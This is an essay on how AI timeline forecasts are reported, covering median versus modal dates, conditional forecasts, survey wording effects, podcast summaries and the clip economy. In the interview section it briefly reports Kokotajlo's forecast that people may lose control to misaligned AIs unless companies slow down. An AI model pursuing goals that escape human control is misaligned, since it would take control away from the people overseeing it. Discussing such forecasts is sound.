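# How AI timeline forecasts are told to the public, and how their hedges get lost

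## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Academic researchers, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and small research groups all make these forecasts. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though there is no generally agreed definition. Other forecasts concern narrower abilities, such as writing all of a company's software, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. The public hears these forecasts through interviews, video clips and headlines, which often reduce a forecast to a single year.

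A full forecast has four parts. The first is a milestone, the defined event being dated. The second is a spread of probability over the years in which the milestone might arrive. The third is a set of conditions, such as that no government orders a slowdown. The fourth is the source of the numbers, which may be the output of a mathematical model or the forecaster's overall judgement after weighing that model against other considerations. A hedge is any word, number or condition that limits how strongly someone asserts a forecast, and it can appear in any of the four parts.

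Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a complete forecast of this kind in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its AI 2027 scenario. Their milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Their dates were overall judgements that assumed development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Halstead's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The group had become more bullish by November. All three August forecasts extend much further after the 50% date than before it. Lifland's 10% date is about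 two and a half years before the 50% date, and the 90% date is more than forty years after it.

### One forecast, three dates

Lopsided spreads like that make single-year summaries treacherous. Take an invented forecaster who considers when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers, and who gives these chances:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
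|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 4% each year | 80% by the end of 2035 |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median year is 2029, because the cumulative probability passes 50% during that year. There is also a one-in-five chance that the forecast event will not have happened by the end of 2035. Three journalists could therefore report the same forecast as "2027", "2029" and "maybe not before 2036" without making an arithmetical mistake. A reader who saw two of these reports would reasonably suppose that two experts disagreed.

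The figure "2027" is the easiest to misread. The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the milestone, but gives it only a 25% chance of arriving then. Using the average date instead doesn't solve the problem, because part of the last 20% of the probability stands for "never", so an average can't be calculated.

These summaries also change as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The probabilities for the remaining years keep their proportions but must now add up to 100%, so each grows by a third. The probability for 2028 rises from 15% to 20%, and the running total reaches about 47% by the end of 2030 and 52% by the end of 2031. The median therefore moves from 2029 to 2031, even though the forecaster's views on how AI develops have not changed.

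Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) seven months after publication, clarifying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Model output and overall judgement

Another number that can be mistaken for a prediction comes from running a forecasting model once, with every input set to its median value. The model's median is calculated differently. Because modellers rarely know the inputs exactly, they run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then take the median of those runs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the single-run result separately, as the "arrival date with median parameters", and warns that it sometimes differs significantly from the median of the many runs.

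Forecasters still adjust these dates to reach their own view. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows how large the adjustment can be. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and did not treat a shortage of training data as a separate obstacle. Lifland also moved the 90% date from 2062 to 2085.

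For a more demanding milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work, Lifland adjusted the model's date in the other direction. AI Futures Project reported in January 2026 that Lifland's overall judgement was about a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. No standard adjustment therefore turns a model's date into its author's opinion, and a reporter who presents that date as the author's prediction may be wrong in either direction.

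### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Go back to the invented forecaster, and suppose that every percentage in the table assumes no deliberate slowdown of AI development. That makes it a conditional forecast, an estimate that holds only if something else is true. The forecaster puts the chance of no slowdown at 70%. If there is one, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 falls to 10%. The unconditional chance by that date is

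0.70 × 0.52 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.364 + 0.030 = 0.394

or about 39%, not 52%. The median year can no longer be 2029. By the end of 2032 the no-slowdown branch contributes 0.70 × 0.68, which is 47.6%, and the slowdown branch adds at least another 3%. So the unconditional median is 2030, 2031 or 2032, depending on how quickly the chances grow after 2029 in a world that has slowed down.

The right figure to report depends on how it will be used. Someone debating whether governments should slow AI down needs the 52%, because it assumes they won't, while someone deciding whether to train as a programmer needs the 39%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) would like more conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little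 about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

Forecasters can lose track of what their own forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its forecasters had not been very clear about whether they were predicting real dates or dates in a world without a slowdown. Their supplementary notes implied that they were allowing for non-technical delays, but they had not thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming no such delays. They now forecast for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but it leaves readers of the older forecasts unsure which assumption those used.

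Adjusting a no-slowdown forecast to allow for a slowdown requires a separate forecast of the slowdown. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel from the Swift Centre, which employs generalist forecasters, to estimate how long deliberate pacing might delay AI that matches top experts. The panel gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. In a December 2026 post, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar took the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown dates and added delays drawn from the panel's answers. This made the median dates a modest seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however near the milestone is, but Oscar expects a slowdown to be more likely if the milestone is further away, because governments would have more time to legislate.

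A forecast date can also be conditional on the event happening at all. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, successful generalist forecasters known as superforecasters, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does come before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading over this result gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below.

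If the condition has an 80% chance of holding, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's opinions. Someone who read only the heading could be out by several years, and in this case would think the experts expected AGI sooner than they did.

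### Why one milestone cannot stand in for another

The AI Futures Project's milestones are a useful scale of AI capability because their definitions are explicit enough to compare. An automated coder can do all of an AI company's programming but may lack research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher also has research taste, and makes the company's human researchers obsolete. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the group treats as its version of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law and medicine as well as computer science. Superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional in their field.

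A date for one of these milestones does not fix the date of any other, because the time between them is also uncertain. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that the world would go from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years, which leaves 40% for something longer. Reporting Lifland's date for an automated coder as the date for superintelligence would therefore make superintelligence seem closer than Lifland forecast, by an uncertain amount.

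The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also gives different odds for different capabilities. It describes the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 as likely, and gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts have the same deadline and assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. But a newspaper that merged them into "human-level AI by the end of 2027" would have to choose between "likely" and a probability that may be below 50%.

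AGI is the hardest term to handle because each forecaster defines it differently. Sarma and colleagues use it mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. For its 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when one would exist. A footnote to the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

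Stricter milestones get later dates, even from the same experts. In the same spring survey, the median LEAP expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. For AGI, with the condition attached, the corresponding year was 2050.

Forecasts that use the same term can define it differently. "High-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, appears in many surveys. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the forecasters' median was 2030. In the largest academic survey, it means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, physical work included, and the median was 2047. The definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because the first survey polled AI forecasting enthusiasts and the second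 polled publishing researchers, who answered in 2023. Sarma and colleagues similarly attribute some of the disagreement across the field to definitions, but they also think that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### How the question moves the answer

That academic survey is also the best evidence on how wording affects the answers. The research group AI Impacts ran it in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The dates they gave are now outdated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters or the public but still underestimated the pace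 of progress. The survey's experiments are much less outdated, because they compare the researchers' answers with each other and not with events.

The 2023 survey randomly split researchers into two groups, asking one for the probability of HLMI by given years and the other for the years by which it would reach given probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a similar survey from 2019, prints both forms of the question: "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" and "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" In 2023, the researchers who gave probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, while those who gave years reached it after 17. A person with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way.

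The researchers were assigned a form at random, so the two halves should have held much the same views, and the wording is the obvious explanation for why one form gave a wait twice as long as the other. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. They fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers, averaged the curves from both halves with equal weight, and found the year where the average crosses 50%, which is the much-quoted 2047. If the survey had used only one form, the headline year would have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the form.

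The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is stranger. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs, or very nearly. The HLMI question, which 1,714 researchers answered, was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Respondents to both were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. For a 10% chance, the years were 2027 and 2037.

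*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports this gap, with 352 researchers in the 2016 survey giving 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so only that forecast was conditional. The occupations question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation feel further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work, or considered adoption despite being told not to.

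The journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, includes another check. The surveyed researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median time remaining would be 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. That gives some reason to think the occupations figure is the outlier, though each projection covers only one area of AI.

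Summarising the survey for policymakers, Sarma and colleagues wrote that full automation of labour, the milestone forecast for 2116, "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But the survey question had told respondents to leave adoption out. Grace and colleagues suspected that some respondents had misread the question in this way. Sarma and colleagues' review, though careful, defined the milestone according to that misreading, which made the puzzling 2116 figure seem sensible.

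In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. But as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey had asked what *percentage of panelists* would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. By titotal's estimate, a panelist who believed there was a 23% chance of rapid progress, but allowed for some colleagues choosing the wrong scenario, should have answered about 35%. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

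The institute corrected its wording. It also had a decent reason for the odd design. In 2030 it can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts against them, whereas people may still be arguing over whether progress was "really" rapid. It added that the report's main findings did not depend on this item, and titotal accepts that. But the correction cannot show what the respondents meant. Some of them probably gave a share of panelists and some a probability, and the published 23% is an average of both.

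## How an interview changes an estimate

In a written forecast, the forecaster chooses the milestone, prints the spread of dates and states the conditions, whereas in an interview the host chooses the question and the forecaster has a few seconds to start answering. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 27 November 2026 shows how much this can change an estimate. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to discuss how soon superintelligence might arrive. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes a transcript with a written summary above it, so readers can compare what the guests said with the host's account.

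### Who gets invited

Erdil was the sceptic in this conversation, but Patel gives Erdil's median year for full automation as 2040, which is earlier than the big academic survey's 2047 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. The comparison is loose because the milestones differ. Still, listeners had no way of knowing that the sceptic's dates were earlier than the average expert's, and anyone who took the two guests for the two ends of expert opinion would have missed roughly the half of experts who expect slower progress. That may matter little, since experts have mostly underestimated AI progress.

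The same few people also keep meeting. A sponsor's message in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), a September episode, advertised an October panel on whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI rapidly improves AI. The trading firm Jane Street was to host it, with Kokotajlo and Erdil among the four panellists. Jane Street also sponsored the November episode. The likeliest explanation is that few people have detailed timeline forecasts and enjoy defending them in public, so hosts keep inviting the same ones. Popularity helps too. When introducing Kokotajlo on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host mentioned that around a million people had visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks.

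Other guests get invited because of where they have worked. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, called Coxon "the media darling of the moment" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people inside the companies believe. Those people could still be wrong, and Marcus complained that the media rarely distinguish what Coxon is in a position to know from what lies outside Coxon's expertise.

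### The question and the demand for a number

Hosts often build a forecast into their questions. Douthat (2025) opened *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, his New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, by asking, among other things, when Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, would be "fully operational". He was presumably joking, but he asked when this would happen, not whether it would. The 80,000 Hours host was more careful, describing AI 2027 as an account of how the world "might" reach AGI by 2027.

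Patel's first question to Erdil also took a side. Patel said that he and a previous guest had already explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon, then asked Erdil why it was unlikely. Three days earlier, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel had said that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and called this "a wild claim". He is open about his view, and he has also spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities. Having an opinion may well help a host ask better questions, but this question presented Erdil's view to listeners as an objection to the previous guest's.

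In an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Erdil why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years when AI had improved so much in the previous two. Tamay Besiroglu, the other guest, had just pointed out that the answer depended on whether AI had to do "literally everything" that can be done remotely or only most of it. Erdil answered for everything. On that definition, Besiroglu said he would take Erdil's forecast and shade it "by five years or by 20% or something". Those adjustments are nearly the same, since 20% of 30 years is six years. But Besiroglu was plainly improvising, and reporting his forecast as Erdil's date minus five years would make it look far more considered than it was.

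### What Kokotajlo corrected

Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is "likely to kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo began by saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He claimed that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals are not the ones people intended.

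Kokotajlo had changed both the outcome and the condition. Losing control of AI could lead to extinction, but it is a different event that people could survive. The condition matters even more to a listener deciding what to do, because it makes Kokotajlo's forecast an argument for slowing the companies down. Without it, the forecast sounds as if it will come true whatever anyone does.

Kokotajlo then said that full automation of AI research "seems like it's going to happen in 2027", allowed that it might be 2028 or 2029, and settled on "slightly more likely than not in 2027". A listener who heard only the first phrase would have thought 2027 was nearly certain. Patel had asked about extreme superintelligence, but Kokotajlo's date was for the automation of AI research, which he treated as an earlier step. He thought progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot after that, though with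 some uncertainty.

Interviews do not always make forecasts bolder. Seventeen days before the episode came out, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had written that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's spoken estimate for nearly the same milestone was, if anything, slightly weaker.

### How "10–20%" became "around 20%"

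Erdil's estimate changed more than Kokotajlo's. Erdil thought a "software-only singularity" was "maybe" 10–20% likely over the next three years. In this scenario, the stock of computer chips and most of the data stay fixed, but better AIs find more efficient ways of using them for AI research. That produces still better AIs, and the loop continues long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Patel restated Erdil's estimate twice, first in the next question and later in the written summary.

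| Version | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's answer | Software-only singularity | Next three years | Maybe 10–20% |
| Patel's next question | Extreme superintelligence | Next few years | 10–20% |
| Patel's summary | Intelligence explosion producing AIs better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Around 20% |

The event in the question is not the one Erdil described. Superintelligence could arrive by another route, such as a great many more chips, or a software-only singularity could fizzle out before reaching it. The summary's event is closer to Erdil's, but its deadline is earlier. Three years from late November 2026 is 36 months, while "before 2029" leaves only 25. If Erdil's 10–20% applies evenly across the three years, the chance for the shorter period is

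10% × 25/36 ≈ 7% to 20% × 25/36 ≈ 14%

so a summary with the earlier deadline should have given a lower figure, and Patel gave the top of the original range. Erdil might not spread the chance evenly, and may have offered a firmer number later in a conversation that lasted well over an hour. Nor is the difference large enough to change what most listeners would do. It does bring Erdil closer to Kokotajlo's "over 50%", in a summary that reports the two agreeing that there is "not a huge difference in probability" between them.

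### "Expects superintelligence next year"

Patel also writes in the summary that Kokotajlo, "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The sentence describes the closing segment on predictions for 2027, which starts an hour and nine minutes into the episode. Kokotajlo may have made a stronger claim there than in the opening minutes, so whether Patel's wording is fair depends on that segment.

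Kokotajlo's opening answer alone would not support a chance above 50% of superintelligence in 2027. Suppose "slightly more likely than not" means 55%, and "more likely than not" means 70%. The chance that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 and that a large acceleration follows is then 0.55 × 0.70, or about 39%. The acceleration would also have to produce superintelligence before the end of December. Kokotajlo did not give those exact percentages, but only fairly generous ones would bring the result above 50%.

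The written forecast gives Patel more support. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028, and they say Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them. If Kokotajlo's estimate is near the top of that range, "expects" is a reasonable word for AI at that level, but superintelligence, as the group defines it, is much more demanding.

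In the next sentence Patel gives Erdil's "median for full automation" as 2040, keeping both the statistic and the milestone. The other guest's 2027 date is for a different event, and "expects" may not mean a median, but a reader who sees the two dates together may conclude that the guests are thirteen years apart on the same question. Even on a single event, two people who differ modestly about the next few years can have medians many years apart, because so much of the probability lies in the long tail.

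Critics use the same shorthand as sympathetic hosts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the 35–65% and its milestone correctly, then summarizes: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." Yet his first objection to the forecast depends on distinguishing between milestones. He argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research does not show that AI will soon match experts in other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. The forecasters are partly to blame for the shorthand, because they put "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in the title of their post. Patel's summaries also sometimes keep the hedges. *Paul Christiano* (2026), from earlier the same month, gives Christiano's forecast as "1 in 3" and includes its assumption of no slowdown.

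### What confidence earns

Research on experts and advisers suggests that guests can gain by sounding sure. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that better-known experts forecast worse than less famous ones. In experiments that Price and Stone published in 2004, people preferred advisers who expressed more confidence. Together, these findings suggest that audiences reward confidence and hosts invite the people audiences like, so the most familiar voices end up being the overconfident ones.

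This is plausible, but neither study was about AI. The link between fame and poor forecasts does not show which causes which, since bold claims may bring invitations and frequent invitations may encourage bold claims. Preferring a confident adviser is sensible when confidence usually goes with knowledge, as it often does with plumbers and surgeons. It is riskier with timeline forecasts because listeners may wait years to find out who was right. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people in the field, is a counterexample because he used the opening of a popular podcast to make his position sound less dramatic.

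### Musk's moving deadline

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and develops the Grok chatbot, often hedges much less. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, he posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus thinks Musk had "quietly" pushed the date back by two years.

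Marcus is right about the pattern, although only the later milestone excludes physical work. Musk's first deadline was about 20 months away when he gave it. More than two years later, he gave a new one that was still 16 months away. He also hedged less after missing the first deadline, at least in this pair of forecasts. The 2024 version included "my guess", "probably" and "around", while the 2026 version just has "will".

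Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, looked at Musk's record more widely. They searched his posts, news stories and interviews, and used an AI research tool, to find predictions whose deadlines had passed. Of 43 such predictions, 7 came true on time (about 16%), including 2 of the 17 about cars and Tesla and 2 of the 10 about SpaceX. Musk has said that he generally aims for dates he has a 50% chance of meeting, so half his predictions should be late and half early. If all 43 had been independent and each had a 50% chance, 7 or fewer would come true about once in 220,000 tries. They were not independent, since one delay at Tesla can make several predictions late, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation for so large a shortfall.

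The count has weaknesses. Greenberg and M. sometimes had to infer a deadline from phrases such as "much longer", and they accept that journalists may write more about Musk's failures than his successes, which would make the failures easier to find. Only one of the 43 predictions concerned AI, and it failed. A single case is almost no evidence of how well Musk forecasts AI, and his record on cars and rockets is only indirect evidence.

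The record also does not show that Musk's latest forecast is wrong. Its deadline is more than a year away, and Lifland and colleagues give close to even odds of a similar milestone by the same date. They differ from Musk here mainly because they published a probability and a condition, which lets readers see how likely they think they are to be wrong.

Marcus says the media "very rarely" challenge Musk, and criticises *The Information* for reporting a recent batch of Musk's predictions without evaluating them. He names Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, who challenged Musk in an interview, as an exception. Another exception was Fortune (2024), whose report on the April 2024 forecast reminded readers that Musk had promised self-driving Teslas for years, that SpaceX's target for Mars had slipped from 2024 to 2029, and that the Cybertruck had arrived more than two years late.

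### Who profits from the date

Marcus believes the errors have a commercial cause, because they always lean in the direction that would raise Musk's share prices. Fortune made the point more mildly, noting that Musk's forecasts are often premature when he is selling the product, and that he wanted Grok to compete in AI. The pattern fits a sales motive, but it would look the same if Musk sincerely overestimated what his companies could do or announced early dates to hurry his staff. Greenberg and M. considered the marketing and motivation explanations but chose to judge Musk by the 50% standard he had set himself.

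Bets are one way to test sincerity. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet against an earlier AGI forecast. Marcus says he also offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each of the two later forecasts and got no reply. Musk's silence is weak evidence about his sincerity, since the money would hardly matter to him.

One can find a motive for almost any date. Erdil works for a company that profits from excitement about AI, yet he gave the lower estimate in Patel's episode. He also argued that it is too early to pause AI development, which suits an AI company. Kokotajlo's early dates bring his group attention, but when he left OpenAI in 2024 he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which, according to 80,000 Hours, put millions of dollars in equity at risk. Marcus writes a newsletter for people who like to read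 that AI companies are exaggerating, and Patel sells advertising. Interviewers should still ask about money, especially when the speaker runs a company whose value depends on the answer. But a motive does not show how far an estimate is wrong, whereas a track record can give some idea.

When a forecaster's estimate changes, a follow-up question may be more useful than suspicion. Marcus faults a *TIME* interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, and now thought it "may happen". Marcus objects that thirteen months earlier Altman had been saying that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two statements do not contradict each other, because they concern different levels of ability. Altman did hedge with "may", but the word is so vague that the interviewer could usefully have asked what probability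 he had in mind.

### Room for correction

Long interviews leave time for questions like that, and for guests to object to how the host has described them. Kokotajlo corrected Patel in his first reply. Besiroglu could point out that the date depended on what "drop-in remote worker" meant, and Erdil could say which meaning he had in mind. Someone whose forecast is quoted once in a news story has no such chance to correct or clarify it, and may not see the story until it is published.

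Kokotajlo's correction also had some effect. Patel wrote afterwards that he had expected a debate, but the guests agreed much more than he thought they would. His summary does not repeat the claim that Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. But it leaves out the condition about slowing the companies down, so people who read only the summary won't learn that Kokotajlo's forecast depends on it.

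## How titles, trailers and clips present an interview

More people see an interview's title than read its summary, and many of them never watch the interview. The title, thumbnail, trailer and summary make up the packaging, which the host's team usually produces. A clip is a short extract that circulates separately from the full interview. Anyone with a copy of the video can make one, including the host, fans, opponents and strangers who want views.

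Many shows open with a trailer of the guest's most striking moments. If the trailer includes a forecast, listeners hear it before the question that prompted it, which may not come for another hour.

Platforms reward packaging that gets attention. YouTube lets a channel test up to three thumbnails on different viewers and compares how much watch time each one gets. Short-video feeds play clips automatically, so viewers don't have to click. According to *What is clipping and how is it changing social media* (2025), an explainer from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, these feeds give more weight to engagement than to follower count, so an account with very few followers can reach a large audience. The explainer gives the example of its writer, who kept seeing clips of Joe Rogan's podcast on Instagram without ever having listened to the show or searched for his name.

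Many people get news in these formats. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025) found that 65% of people across the countries it surveyed watched news video on social media each week, up from 52% in 2020. In the United States, 15% had listened to a news podcast in the previous week. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that a fifth of American adults regularly got news on TikTok, up from 3% in 2020. These figures cover all kinds of news, so they don't show how many people have seen or heard an AI forecast this way.

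### The clipping trade

Some people now cut clips for a living. A company or podcaster offers a fixed sum per thousand views, and freelance "clippers" compete for it by cutting long recordings into short videos and posting them from their own accounts. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) reports that an agency offered $1 per thousand views for clips of Major League Baseball games, and an AI start-up offered $25 for clips about its product. It also reports that Polymarket, a prediction market, offered 50 cents per thousand from a total budget of $70,000, enough to pay for 140 million views.

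Emrah Bayraktar, who runs a network of 40,000 clippers, puts their average age between 16 and 24. A 19-year-old student near Chicago told the same reporter that clipping for influencers and technology founders brought in about $4,000 a month.

Clippers often post dozens of copies of a clip, hoping that one goes viral. On the podcast Kickoff Sessions, the head of a clipping agency said that an average campaign produced 2,000 to 10,000 clips and that the agency paid only for those that followed the rules and got views. He was promoting his own business, but the numbers are plausible. *The Clip Economy is Eating Everything*, a column by Goldstein for the audio trade, credits one 20-year-old influencer with 69,000 clips and more than 2.2 billion views. That averages about 32,000 views a clip, which would earn the clipper $32 at a dollar per thousand views.

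This system can strip the hedges from a forecast even if nobody means to mislead. Suppose a thousand people each cut a one-minute clip from the same interview. Some will choose the part where the guest defines terms, and others will choose the boldest sentence. Feeds then show the bold clips to far more people, so clippers learn to pick bold sentences from the next interview.

The client can also decide what goes into a clip. Mia Sato reported for *The Verge* on an April 2026 campaign to promote the AI company Perplexity, which sponsors Rogan's podcast. Clippers had to use footage of Rogan discussing AI with guests such as the actor Bradley Cooper (quoted in Longreads, 2026). The clips also had to mention Perplexity, and clippers earned $1.20 per thousand views, according to a copy of the report on techyes. The clips had to carry a "sponsored" tag, but many campaigns don't require one. Perplexity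 told Sato it had no knowledge of the service running the campaign.

For some shows, the clips are now the main product. TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI bought in 2026, gets about 7,000 views per episode and 257,000 per clip, according to Prof G Media's *The clip economy*. The comparison favors clips, since scrolling past one can count as a view. But Ed Elson, who wrote the essay and co-hosts a markets podcast, told Michigan Public that several people in a row had stopped him in the street to say that they loved his clips and didn't listen to the podcast.

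Platforms promote clips because people watch them, but they also crack down on accounts that repeatedly post duplicates. This may reduce spam, but it doesn't give viewers more context, since an original clip can leave out as much as a copied one.

Most clips of AI researchers are probably unpaid, but they compete in the same feeds as paid ones, and the hosts know it. Patel said in one episode that he had tried, without much success, to get language models to pick clips from his transcripts.

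### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast released an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, under the title *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, began by asking why Karpathy had called this the "decade of agents" and not the year of agents. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code.) Karpathy said he had been responding to other people's talk of a "year of agents", because he thought the industry was over-predicting.

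Patel then asked what would take a decade. Karpathy replied that an agent should be something like an employee or intern you would hire. He already used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but they could not yet fill that role. For example, they did not remember what people told them, and they were poor at operating a computer. He thought fixing all this would take "about a decade". When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy cited some 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it all out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

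Neither of them had yet said "AGI". More than an hour later, Karpathy defined it as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He preferred this older definition, which includes physical work, and complained that people now quietly drop that part. An AI that can lift boxes and wire a house as well as a human is much harder to build than the reliable digital intern he had been discussing. By his own definitions, then, the title attached his ten-year estimate to a harder milestone.

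But the title is defensible. After the interview Karpathy wrote on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI", so he evidently accepted AGI as the milestone as well as the number. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade seemed absurdly long for useful agents but merely slow for full AGI, and suggested that Karpathy's standard for an agent might be so high that only something close to AGI would meet it. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, also noticed the unusual definition of an agent, and agreed that human-replacement agents were not coming in 2025, but said that very good coding agents had already arrived.

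News reports applied Karpathy's forecast to either agents or AGI, and some changed "a decade" to "at least a decade". Coacci (2025) wrote in Fortune's *As workers fear for AI job cuts* that it would be a decade before agents "even work". A day later, Roytburg (2025) reported in the same magazine's *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Karpathy argued AGI was "at least a decade away". Çıtak (2025) used "at least a decade" for agents in *Karpathy*.

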